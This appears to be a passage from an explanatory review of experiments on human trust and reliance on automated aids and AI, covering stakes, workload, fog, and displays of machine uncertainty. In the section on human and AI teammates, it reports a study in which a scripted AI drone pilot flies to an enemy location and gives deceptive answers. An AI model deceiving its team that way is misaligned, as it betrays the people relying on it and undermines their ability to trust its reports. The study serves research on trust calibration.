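Higher stakes raise L, which favours checking. Workload and time pressure raise c, which favours accepting the machine's answer. Uncertainty can favour either. If a car's distance estimate is badly wrong 5 per cent of the time, a driver who checks would notice 80 per cent of those errors, and each unnoticed error costs £100, then checking is worth £4 on average. Fog that cuts the driver's chance of noticing an error to 30 per cent reduces this to £1.50. If the fog also doubles the car's error rate, checking is worth £3.

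### Raising the stakes

In *Delegation of moral tasks to automated agents*, Liehner, Brauner and colleagues (2021) had 43 people each choose 108 times whether to deliver a package by automated vehicle or manually. Manual delivery never failed. The vehicle was 60, 80 or 100 per cent reliable, and participants could estimate its reliability from its record. A picture of the surroundings showed what a failure might harm.

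| What a failure could harm | Choices delegated to the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Only the vehicle | 64% |
| Other people's property | 73% |
| A bystander | 36% |
| Property and a bystander | 42% |

Danger to people reduced reliance, but danger to property did not. In interviews, participants said they considered property damage negligible and took more risks when only property was in danger.

The effect of danger also depended on uncertainty. When the vehicle was perfectly reliable, and so could not hurt anyone, people delegated 83 per cent of the deliveries that took it near a bystander. The average for that kind of delivery was 36 per cent, so they must have delegated only about 13 per cent when the vehicle was less than perfect.

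People had little financial reason to prefer either option, because the researchers set the manual profit 10 per cent above or below the vehicle's profit multiplied by its reliability. Suppose the vehicle would earn $4,000 with 80 per cent reliability and manual delivery would earn $2,880. If a failure earns nothing, the vehicle earns $3,200 on average, $320 more than manual delivery. If every failure also injured someone, a person who considered an injury worse than losing $1,600 ($320 divided by the 20 per cent chance of failure) should deliver the package manually.

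Overall, people delegated 89 per cent of deliveries to the perfect vehicle, 45 per cent to the 80 per cent reliable one and 27 per cent to the 60 per cent reliable one. This fall doesn't show the effect of uncertainty alone, because a less reliable vehicle was also more likely to injure someone. Manual delivery paid more on about half of the trials with the perfect vehicle, so it was often a sensible choice, although Liehner and colleagues suggest that the 89 per cent may show underuse.

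In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) describes an experiment in which 30 people each received $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 of it if they scored too low in a simulated air-defence task. Each person controlled four drones in one area, while an autonomous partner controlled four in another. People with $40 at stake intervened more often in their partner's area than those with $10 at stake.

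Shaw interprets these interventions as a sign of lower trust, but they are a measure of reliance. The scoring rules also show when intervening made sense. Participants gained 50 points if the partner destroyed a high-value enemy in its own area and 30 if they did it themselves, and they lost 30 if the enemy got through. If the partner would succeed with probability p, leaving it alone was worth

50p − 30(1 − p) = 80p − 30

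points on average. A successful intervention was worth 30, so it paid to intervene only if p was below 75 per cent, whether $10 or $40 was at stake. The larger potential loss may have made people doubt their partner, or just try harder. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher.

Shaw's student Satterfield (2016) describes the evidence that risk lowers trust as mixed. That work, a dissertation titled *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, appears to include the same experiment.

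*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports larger experiments on stakes. People answered six hard questions about visual details in films. Some could ask an AI for advice, and everyone could decline to answer. In the conditions with money at stake, a correct answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents.

In one experiment with 812 people, those with access to the AI asked it for advice on 91 per cent of questions when no money was at stake and 82 per cent when it was. In another, with 843 people, the figures were 88 and 76 per cent. The questions were the same with and without money, so this result concerns stakes rather than uncertainty. Asking less often was the better choice because the researchers had chosen questions that the AI would get wrong, although participants did not know this.

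Self-confidence may be part of the explanation. In the first of these experiments, people who had no access to AI were more confident in their answers when money was at stake, with average confidence rising from about 30 to 38. If the money had the same effect on people who could consult the AI, they may have felt less need for the AI's help, as Lee and Moray's rule predicts. The experiments did not measure trust in the AI.

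### Choosing between a person and a machine

Danger may also influence which sources people trust. For *In Automation We Trust?* (2016), Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy through a hostile city. An automated map favoured the route with the fewest past bomb sites and the least enemy territory nearby. In a video, a human intelligence officer recommended a different route. After choosing, the students rated their trust in both sources, their workload and how risky the situation had seemed.

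Students who perceived more risk trusted the officer more, but their trust in the map was not reliably different. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less. Both relationships were modest, with standardised coefficients of 0.23 and −0.25.

All the students faced the same decision, so these are differences between people rather than effects of danger or workload. For example, students who distrusted the map may have worked harder to check it. The workload questionnaire was also a poor measure here, because answers to its questions did not agree well (internal consistency of 0.49). Perceived risk could reflect both uncertainty about the route and fear of the consequences of a wrong route, and the study cannot separate the two.

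Pearson and colleagues contrast their results with those of Lyons and Stokes (2012), who varied the level of risk in a study of 40 people and found that they relied on automation more when risk was higher. Lyons and Stokes did not measure trust, and Pearson and colleagues do not report which routes their students chose. The two findings are compatible because people could trust a human adviser more in a dangerous situation but still follow the machine.

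An experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues (2024) measured both people's stated trust and their reliance. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reports that higher risk lowered trust in an AI relative to a human adviser, but changed stated trust more than reliance.

### Stress and a busy operator

McGuire and Bernkopf, at the Naval Postgraduate School, tested stress and money together in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*. They induced stress with the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard procedure that usually involves giving a speech and doing mental arithmetic in front of a panel. They used payments to motivate some participants. Participants then tried to learn a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one with high reliability and one with low, which alternated every ten rounds.

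Stress and motivation both affected reliance on the more reliable partner, and motivation had the stronger effect. Reliance on the less reliable partner changed less, if at all. People took longer to reject advice than to follow it, especially when it came from the more reliable partner, and motivated people under high stress were the slowest to decide. McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that these people were deliberating more carefully before going against good advice. They do not say in their published summary whether stress and motivation raised or lowered reliance. Stress and motivation are both separate from uncertainty about the pattern itself.

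Daly's experiment varied both workload and doubt about the machine. Forty Air Force officers and cadets directed simulated aircraft against an enemy while software recommended what each aircraft should do. They could accept one recommendation or all the current ones with a click. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

Half the participants read that an enemy attack had recently disabled the system and that its recommendations might now be unreliable. Some people in each half had a high workload, with about two and a half times as many friendly and enemy aircraft. At the end, everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 6.

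| Warned about an attack | Workload | Trust | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Low | 4.72 | 82% |
| No | High | 4.90 | 84% |
| Yes | Low | 3.54 | 42% |
| Yes | High | 3.38 | 62% |

The warning lowered both trust and use, as is commonly expected. But among people who had received it, those with a high workload accepted 20 percentage points more of the recommendations than those with a low workload, even though their trust was no higher. People with a high workload did not have time to check each recommendation or direct the aircraft by hand.

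Daly concludes that workload changes the relationship between trust and use, but the evidence is borderline. A test of whether workload had a larger effect on people who had received the warning gives a p-value of about 0.055, calculated from the published averages. People who had not been warned already accepted more than 80% of recommendations, so their use had little room to rise.

Across all 40 people, the correlation between trust and use was 0.68, far higher than the average of 0.15 in Patton's list. But the warning lowered both trust and use, which would produce a strong correlation even if trust did not predict use within any of the four groups.

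The drop in trust and use is evidence specifically about uncertainty over the machine, and the machine's performance may also have changed. The thesis's text describes only a different briefing, but its diagram of the experiment labels the automation 100 per cent reliable without the attack and 85 per cent reliable with it. If the recommendations did get worse, people may have been reacting to bad advice as well as to the warning.

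### Fog without extra danger

*The Influence of Risk on Driver Trust in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Petersen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a University of Michigan driving-simulator experiment that varied fog and the car's reliability separately. The car kept its lane and speed, and warned drivers about stopped vehicles ahead. Drivers could see a stopped vehicle about 14 seconds before reaching it in clear conditions, but only 7 seconds before in fog. The warnings were either always correct or included 30 per cent false alarms.

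Each person drove in all four combinations while searching for letters on a touchscreen. In every drive, they earned one point for each letter they found and lost 25 points for a collision or an emergency stop.

In preliminary results from 27 drivers, false alarms lowered trust, while fog made little difference. *How internal and external risks affect the relationships* (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper from the same team, also reports that low reliability reduced trust among 37 drivers, while low visibility did not.

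This test comes close to isolating the effect of uncertainty on trust, and trust did not fall. But the fog obscured only the driver's view and left the warnings as accurate as before, so drivers had no reason to think the car less reliable. These results also make it less likely that the rain alone lowered trust during Ebinger's high-risk drive, when the car also swerved and the drivers had more money at stake.

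Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, varied stakes and uncertainty independently. They wrote eight financial problems, one for each combination of high or low stakes, greater or lesser dependence on unpredictable events such as market movements, and advice that was easy or hard to check against an established principle. Each of 285 US adults rated advice on four of the problems. The advice was written in the style of an AI, a financial planner or an online community, and some participants saw a correct or incorrect label for its source.

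High stakes raised concern that the advice was harmful or misleading by 0.44 standard deviations, and lowered ratings of how clear, well reasoned and suitable it was by 0.24. Greater uncertainty had no significant effect on either measure, but it made people more likely to say that the advice acknowledged the risks (by 0.31 standard deviations).

These judgements were closely related to how much people trusted the advice and how comfortable they would feel following it. The results suggest that high stakes threaten trust more than uncertainty does, though the ratings of safety and clarity are not direct measures of trust. Each combination had only one problem, so some of the differences may come from the particular stories. The advice also came in three styles, so the results are not specific to machines.

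### Human and AI teammates when things go wrong

In real emergencies, people often work with other people as well as machines. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. In each team, two participants served as navigator and photographer. The pilot was supposedly an AI, but a trained confederate played it from another room, following a script that limited what it could understand and do.

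The first mission was routine. In the next four, the researchers introduced failures, including lost flight information, broken communication links and fading screens. In some of these missions, the AI itself failed, either by responding improperly to messages or by flying to an enemy location and giving deceptive answers. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission and again after the fifth.

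Bhatti and colleagues conclude that trust between the human partners tended to rise under these degraded conditions, while trust in the AI fell. The rise is doubtful because they report it in the abstract but write in the results section that the navigator's trust in the photographer was significantly higher in routine conditions.

People's behaviour towards the AI did not always match their trust in it. In the degraded missions, navigators sent the AI pilot more information without being asked, even as trust in it declined. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that the pilot may have needed more direction, which often only the navigator could give. The navigators were giving an unreliable teammate extra help rather than relying on it more.

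Uncertainty cannot be singled out as the cause of the fall in trust in the AI. The failures made the situation less predictable and probably increased workload, but they also gave people good evidence that the AI was unreliable. The human teammates had no scripted failures, and working together for several hours may have brought the people on each team closer. The degraded missions also always came after the routine one. In a fairer comparison, some teams would face only screen and communication failures, with an AI pilot that flew correctly throughout, while other teams flew the same number of routine missions.

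## What happens when the machine says how unsure it is

The crews in Bhatti's drone experiment had to find out for themselves that their AI pilot had become unreliable. A machine that can estimate its own chance of being wrong could warn people sooner. Submarine systems have long shown their uncertainty as ellipses on a plot, and designers of other systems have tried numbers, coloured borders, a cartoon face and a beating heart. If uncertainty puts people off machines, showing it should make them trust and use a machine less.

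### Less trust or better-placed trust

Disclosing uncertainty can change how much people rely on a machine overall and which cases they rely on it for. Suppose an aid advises on 200 cases. It is right 90 per cent of the time in the 100 cases where it has good information, and 60 per cent of the time in the 100 where it has poor information. The user, working alone, is right 75 per cent of the time in both kinds of case. In each case the user either follows the aid or keeps their own answer.

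| | Follows the aid when it has good information | Follows the aid when it has poor information | Cases followed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user can't tell the cases apart | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 | 50 |
| The user becomes warier of all advice | 25 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| The user follows only confident advice | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 | 35 |

The user who becomes warier of all advice relies on the aid half as much but gains no accuracy, because the aid and the user are equally accurate on average. The user who follows only confident advice relies on the aid as often as before but makes 30 per cent fewer errors. A researcher who recorded only how often people followed the aid would see no difference between the top and bottom rows.

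The same split holds in general. For each kind of case, let *use* be the share of cases in which the person follows the aid, and let *advantage* be the aid's accuracy minus the person's. Then

accuracy = own accuracy + (average use × average advantage) + covariance(use, advantage)

The covariance is positive when people use the aid more in the cases where its advantage is greater. In the bottom row of the table, average use is 0.5, average advantage is zero and the covariance is 0.075. Accuracy is therefore 0.75 + 0 + 0.075 = 0.825, or 35 errors in 200 cases.

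Trust ratings have the same two parts. A single rating at the end of an experiment captures only the average.

### Cockpits and cars

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail call for roughly opposite responses, so a pilot who acts on a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

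Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. The better estimates are evidence of better calibration, and the reversals suggest that pilots treated the aid's diagnosis as provisional. Neither result means that they trusted the aid less. Like the user in the top row of the table, pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability could not tell a strong diagnosis from a weak one.

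Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, studied the question in a driving simulator. Participants did other tasks while a highly automated car drove, and had to work with the car to stay safe. Only some saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain, but all experienced both high and low reliability.

When the automation failed, drivers with the uncertainty symbol had a longer *time to collision*, the number of seconds left before a crash if nobody changes speed or course. They seemed more aware of the situation and knew more about how the system could fail. Contrary to the common expectation, the symbol also raised their trust ratings.

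In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tracked how trust changed with a car's uncertainty, which a single rating cannot show. They put 34 people in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles per hour for 20 minutes, in fog that varied the visibility between about 90 metres and a kilometre. Everyone searched for targets on a tablet, and one group also saw the car's uncertainty displayed as a beating heart. The heart rate rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog, and the screen flashed red whenever the rate increased. At several points the experimenter asked drivers to rate, as a percentage, how much they trusted the system to drive safely.

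Drivers with the heart display trusted the car less as the fog thickened. They also did less of the tablet task and watched the road more. Drivers without the display could see the same fog, but their trust didn't vary with visibility. Fog also made little difference to trust in the University of Michigan experiments, but there it didn't affect the car's warnings. Kunze and colleagues used fog to represent a real problem for the car's sensors. On that assumption, trust that didn't change with the fog was badly calibrated, and the display corrected this.

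Near the end of the drive, the car asked drivers to take over when it was seven seconds from hitting a stopped vehicle. The smallest time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds with the display and 1.64 seconds without it. At a constant 70 miles per hour, the difference is about 35 metres. Drivers with the display also swerved less sharply, but they did not react significantly faster. When the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive and asked about the surrounding traffic, these drivers had answered more questions correctly. This suggests the display helped by getting people to look at the road before the emergency.

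The experiment's conditions favored the display, however. Everyone drove the same scenario, and the only takeover came in thick fog, when the heart was beating fastest. If the heart had often raced without anything happening, drivers might have learned to ignore it, as people do with frequent false alarms. The red flash could also have worked as a simple alarm. An experimenter could test this by giving a third group the same flashes at random moments.

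Kunze and colleagues did not find that drivers with the display trusted the car more in clear conditions, although Beller's results suggest they might. They point out that Beller's symbol was a schematic face, which may have made the car seem more human than a heartbeat did. They also describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013) that used seven bars to show a car's uncertainty. Drivers with the bars spent more time looking away from the road than drivers without them, yet took over faster when they had to. Kunze's display, by contrast, made people look at the road more when the car was unsure. Both responses are sensible uses of the information, so monitoring time is a poor measure of whether a display works.

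In a driving-simulator study, Krueger compared assistance signals that pointed to a precise location with signals that also showed how uncertain the location was. Drivers understood the signals that showed uncertainty, used them to drive more safely, and rated them as useful and satisfying as the precise ones.

### Adding uncertainty without changing trust

Several experiments have added uncertainty to displays that already explained a machine's behaviour. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe one with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. Each person used four versions of its display:

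- its surroundings, resources and current goal
- the same, with the main reason for its action
- the same, with its predictions, such as when it would arrive
- the same, with its uncertainty, drawn as a halo around some of the icons

Trust was highest when the display included predictions but no uncertainty, and significantly higher than with either simpler version. Adding uncertainty lowered trust slightly, but not significantly. It did not improve people's awareness of what the robot was doing or affect their workload. People may not have needed the information in the halos for this task.

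*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, a short paper on two experiments by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), reports the same pattern. Trust rose as the display explained more, but did not rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. The two papers share several authors and probably some data, so this one adds little independent support.

These results are evidence against a large loss of trust, but they do not show that disclosure never changes trust. The researchers averaged over moments when the robot's uncertainty was low and moments when it was high. If people trusted the robot more when the halos were small and less when they were large, the average could stay level. Chen and Lakhmani suggest that showing uncertainty can raise trust in a less reliable machine because people come to trust its assessment of its own limits. That would explain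 Beller's result, but the squad experiment shows no such rise.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of showing people how an aid had reached its answer, rather than how confident it was. For each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose one of two uninhabited vehicles, such as a drone or a boat. The aid recommended one after comparing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. It sometimes left out a hazard, such as a thunderstorm, or miscalculated its effect. All participants saw the final scores, and half also saw which hazards the aid had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The aid was correct on 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others.

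Average trust was 3.14 out of 5 with the more reliable aid and 2.30 with the less reliable one. The extra detail had no significant effect on trust. (Participants had also read beforehand that their aid was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", so the descriptions may account for part of the difference.)

The detail did change how people used the aid. Gegoff and colleagues counted a success when someone accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the information behind it was accurate. When the recommendation was correct, people succeeded on 94 per cent of missions with the detail and 88 per cent without it. They did worse with the less reliable aid when they lacked the detail, but about equally well with both aids when they had it. Correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with the detail and 18.0 without it.

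Participants rated their trust only once, after the last mission, so the rating could not show whether their trust had become more selective. Their behaviour suggests that it had, at least for good advice, but the detail did not help them catch bad advice. Among people given the detail, those with the less reliable aid rejected 76 per cent of the wrong recommendations and those with the more reliable aid rejected 65 per cent. The 65 per cent figure is based on at most a dozen missions per person, but it suggests that people may not examine even clear information once they trust a machine.

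The kind of work a robot is doing may also affect whether explaining its reasoning raises trust. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports an experiment in which more information about the robot's reasoning raised trust, but only while the robot was collecting or filtering information. People who saw a robot make an error trusted it less than those who never did.

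### Advice with an interval around it

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether adding a margin of error makes people less likely to follow advice. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants. People first made their own forecasts, mostly of sports results, and then saw a forecast from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human adviser. Half saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points in a football game. The rest also saw an interval, such as a 75 per cent chance of between 30 and 60 points, except that one study had two groups that saw intervals. Participants then made a final forecast and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

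In most of the studies, people chose between their own forecast and the adviser's. In two, they could revise their own forecast, and the researchers calculated the weight of advice. Both methods measure reliance. The table lists six of the 12 studies.

| Forecast | Measure | Best guess alone | With an interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, one choice for all games | Chose the model | 10.4% | 17.5% |
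| Baseball, study with the opposite result | Chose the model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Baseball, random advice from a "human" | Chose the adviser | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| American football, largest study | Chose the model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| COVID-19 deaths in the US | Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Other people's preferences | Chose the adviser | 34.8% | 40.6 to 40.8% |

In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed advice more when it came with an interval, and the difference was significant in seven. In the remaining study they followed it slightly less, but that difference was not significant. The gain in the sports studies averaged about 3 percentage points, so intervals did not eliminate people's reluctance to use a better forecaster.

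Participants in 11 of the studies also rated their confidence in the adviser, which gives some evidence about trust. An interval raised these ratings significantly in five of the studies, but participants gave them after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice. In the study of other people's preferences, participants rated the accuracy of each piece of advice just before deciding. The average rating was 5.37 out of 9 for a best guess alone and about 5.7 with an interval, although the best guesses were the same.

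Part of the explanation may be that an interval shows people how far off their own guess is. The effect was larger when their first guess lay outside it. In the COVID-19 study, about three-quarters of people had guessed outside the interval, and seeing it raised their average weight of advice from 0.49 to 0.56. Among those who had guessed inside it, the weight fell from 0.43 to 0.37. The small average increase combines these two opposite changes.

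This is close to Lee and Moray's rule, in which people compare their trust in the machine with their self-confidence. In the preferences study, though, showing people an interval did not change how accurate they rated themselves on average. Perhaps people whose own estimates fell inside the interval became more confident and those whose estimates fell outside became less so, but the overall averages cannot show whether this happened.

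Moving towards a forecast when your own guess falls outside its interval makes sense if the forecast is good, but is a mistake if it is worthless. In the baseball study with random advice, participants' own forecasts were more accurate than the adviser's, yet seeing an interval still made them choose the adviser more often. When their guess lay outside the interval, they chose the random advice 59 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for people who saw no interval. Another study compared good and random advice and found no sign that the effect of an interval depended on the quality of the advice.

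Gaertig and Simmons also report that a 95 per cent interval was as persuasive as a 75 per cent one. For the same forecast, the 95 per cent interval has to be wider because it has to contain the answer more often. The adviser was therefore equally uncertain in both conditions and only described the uncertainty differently, so the finding does not mean that people ignore the amount of uncertainty.

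In Holstein's house-price experiments, by contrast, people moved less towards the AI's estimate as its range grew wider. The results are compatible because Holstein varied how uncertain the advice was, while Gaertig and Simmons varied whether the uncertainty was shown. Asrzad's insurance experiment is harder to reconcile, because people relied less on predictions when they came with uncertainty information.

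The difference might come from what people expected beforehand, which none of these experiments recorded. A football fan who sees only "45 points" may assume that such forecasts are often off by 25, and would find a margin of 15 reassuring. Someone who assumes that an AI can calculate an insurance bill almost exactly would find the same relative margin alarming. If this explanation is right, disclosing uncertainty raises reliance when the uncertainty is smaller than people had assumed and lowers it when it is larger.

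### What users know, and which errors they see

Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked whether showing an AI's uncertainty helps people combine its advice with what they already know. Their 201 online participants identified 32 pictures of plants and animals. They first chose one of six labels without help, then saw the labels ranked by an AI and chose again. About half also saw the probability that the AI gave each label, as a number and a coloured bar.

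Final accuracy was 57 per cent with the probabilities and 52 per cent without them. Average confidence was 58 per cent with them and 56 per cent without, and the difference was not significant. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 1 point with the probabilities and 5 without. People who saw the probabilities were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often. Both groups rated the AI's trustworthiness at 3.5 out of 5.

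Users differed in a way the average confidence doesn't show. Those who said they knew more about the subject were appropriately less confident when they saw the probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people treat an AI as a second opinion, while others treat it as an expert. But the probabilities did not help people contribute much beyond the AI's own answers. The AI's first choice was right for 59 per cent of the pictures, so either group would have done better by always accepting it.

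*Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of error that a model marked as low-confidence. The model sorted pictures into cats and dogs, and 130 people had 18 seconds to correct its mistakes in each set of 15. It made five mistakes per set and put a yellow border, meaning low confidence, around all five. Half the participants saw mistakes on cats and dogs that the model should have recognised, while the others saw mistakes on squirrels and other animals that it had never learned to classify.

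People who saw the model's low confidence about unfamiliar animals, such as a squirrel, said they understood better how it worked. But they did not rate its performance higher, and they were no more willing to rely on it in future. They responded faster and corrected fewer mistakes.

All the participants saw the confidence borders, so the experiment cannot show whether borders are better than none. Harris and colleagues cite earlier work by members of the same team that comes closer to answering that question. In one experiment, people did better and decided faster with a model that gave accurate confidence levels than with one that always reported high confidence, and they also rated its performance more highly. In another, people considered a model least trustworthy when it performed badly and expressed high confidence. Reporting high confidence can therefore reduce trust in a machine more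 than reporting doubt does, at least once people can see its mistakes.

### Language models that hedge

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can express uncertainty in ordinary sentences. But it can also write a fluent paragraph that shows no doubt about an answer it has calculated to be little better than a guess.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the models' internal confidence with readers' estimates of whether the answers were correct. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, they tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no better.

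The researchers distinguished the *calibration gap*, which is the difference between readers' confidence and the model's own, from the *discrimination gap*, which is how much better the model is than its readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model gives one answer a 90 per cent chance of being right and another 50 per cent. Readers who give both 85 per cent are too confident on average, and they also cannot tell which answer to check. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to match the model's internal confidence. People's judgements of accuracy, which are one part of trust, therefore improved, but this does not establish what they would do with the answers.

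In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

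In this experiment, disclosing uncertainty lowered both trust and reliance, as commonly expected, and people were better off for it. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. One possible reason is that readers take "I'm not sure" to mean that the system doesn't know, but "It's not clear" to mean that nobody knows, which gives them less reason to look for a better source. The experiment did not test this explanation, and finding a significant effect for only one phrasing does not prove that the two differ.

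Words also leave more room for misunderstanding than numbers do. "I'm not sure" could mean a 40 per cent chance of being right to one reader and 70 per cent to another. Gaertig and Simmons, who tested only advisers that gave numbers, caution that people often use verbal probabilities differently, so their results may not extend to a chatbot that hedges in prose.

### When disclosure helps and what it costs

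A machine's stated confidence helps only if it is accurate. In the example with 200 cases, the user who followed only confident advice made 35 errors. If the aid's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, the same strategy would produce about 50 errors, no better than before. If the aid were most confident when it had the poorest information, the user would follow it when it was least reliable and make 65 errors.

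Users also need a better option when the machine is unsure. Suppose the cases that are hard for the aid are also hard for the user, who gets only 50 per cent of them right. The user would make 60 errors by ignoring the aid whenever it is unsure, but 50 by following it throughout. A driver in thick fog may be in this position if the car warns that its distance estimate is doubtful. The estimate may still be better than the driver's own, and the useful response is to slow down rather than judge the gap by eye.

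Acting on a warning also takes time. Harris's participants lost 25 cents of a $5 bonus for every picture that was still wrong at the end of a set. They earned $3.30 on average, which implies about seven wrong pictures out of 75. The model had marked all its mistakes in yellow, but participants apparently couldn't always find and correct them in 18 seconds.

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) found in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that the way an AI's confidence is displayed can determine whether people choose the right answer. Their 104 participants answered customers' emails by choosing from eight prepared replies, which an AI had ranked. One group saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal number, and the other saw it as a green, yellow or red traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked a wrong reply first and the correct one second.

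For one of these emails, the AI gave its top choice, which was wrong, 0.50 and the correct reply 0.24. Of the people who saw those numbers, 96 per cent chose correctly, compared with 84 per cent of those who saw a yellow light beside the wrong reply and a red light beside the correct one. For the other email, the AI gave the wrong reply 0.57 and the correct one 0.43, and both had yellow lights. Only 66 per cent of the people who saw the numbers chose correctly, compared with 88 per cent of those who saw the lights.

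The lights exaggerated the difference in one case and hid it in the other. Hiding it seems to have helped because people had to read both replies and decide for themselves. The experiment can't establish a general rule from only two such emails, shown in a fixed order, and the researchers could not explain a difference that another email produced. Neither format was better overall. Every group received uncertainty information, so the results concern how to disclose uncertainty, not whether to disclose it.

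The effects on time and effort vary just as much. Gegoff's participants decided faster and reported a lower workload when the aid showed its calculations (53.0 out of 100, compared with 57.6), perhaps because the graphics saved them from doing the arithmetic. Markus and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between numbers and lights. But Chen and Lakhmani describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2014) in which information about sensor accuracy improved trust and target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload. Markus and colleagues cite other research in which designs that made users stop and think reduced overreliance but were less pleasant to use.

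The heart display burdened Kunze's drivers even when the car was safe. They reported significantly more effort than drivers without it, and found fewer targets on the tablet even in clear air. Before the takeover request, they spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at the heart, and many particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues suggest replacing it with a signal that people can notice out of the corner of an eye, so that drivers would not have to look away from the road to learn that the car was having trouble with the fog.
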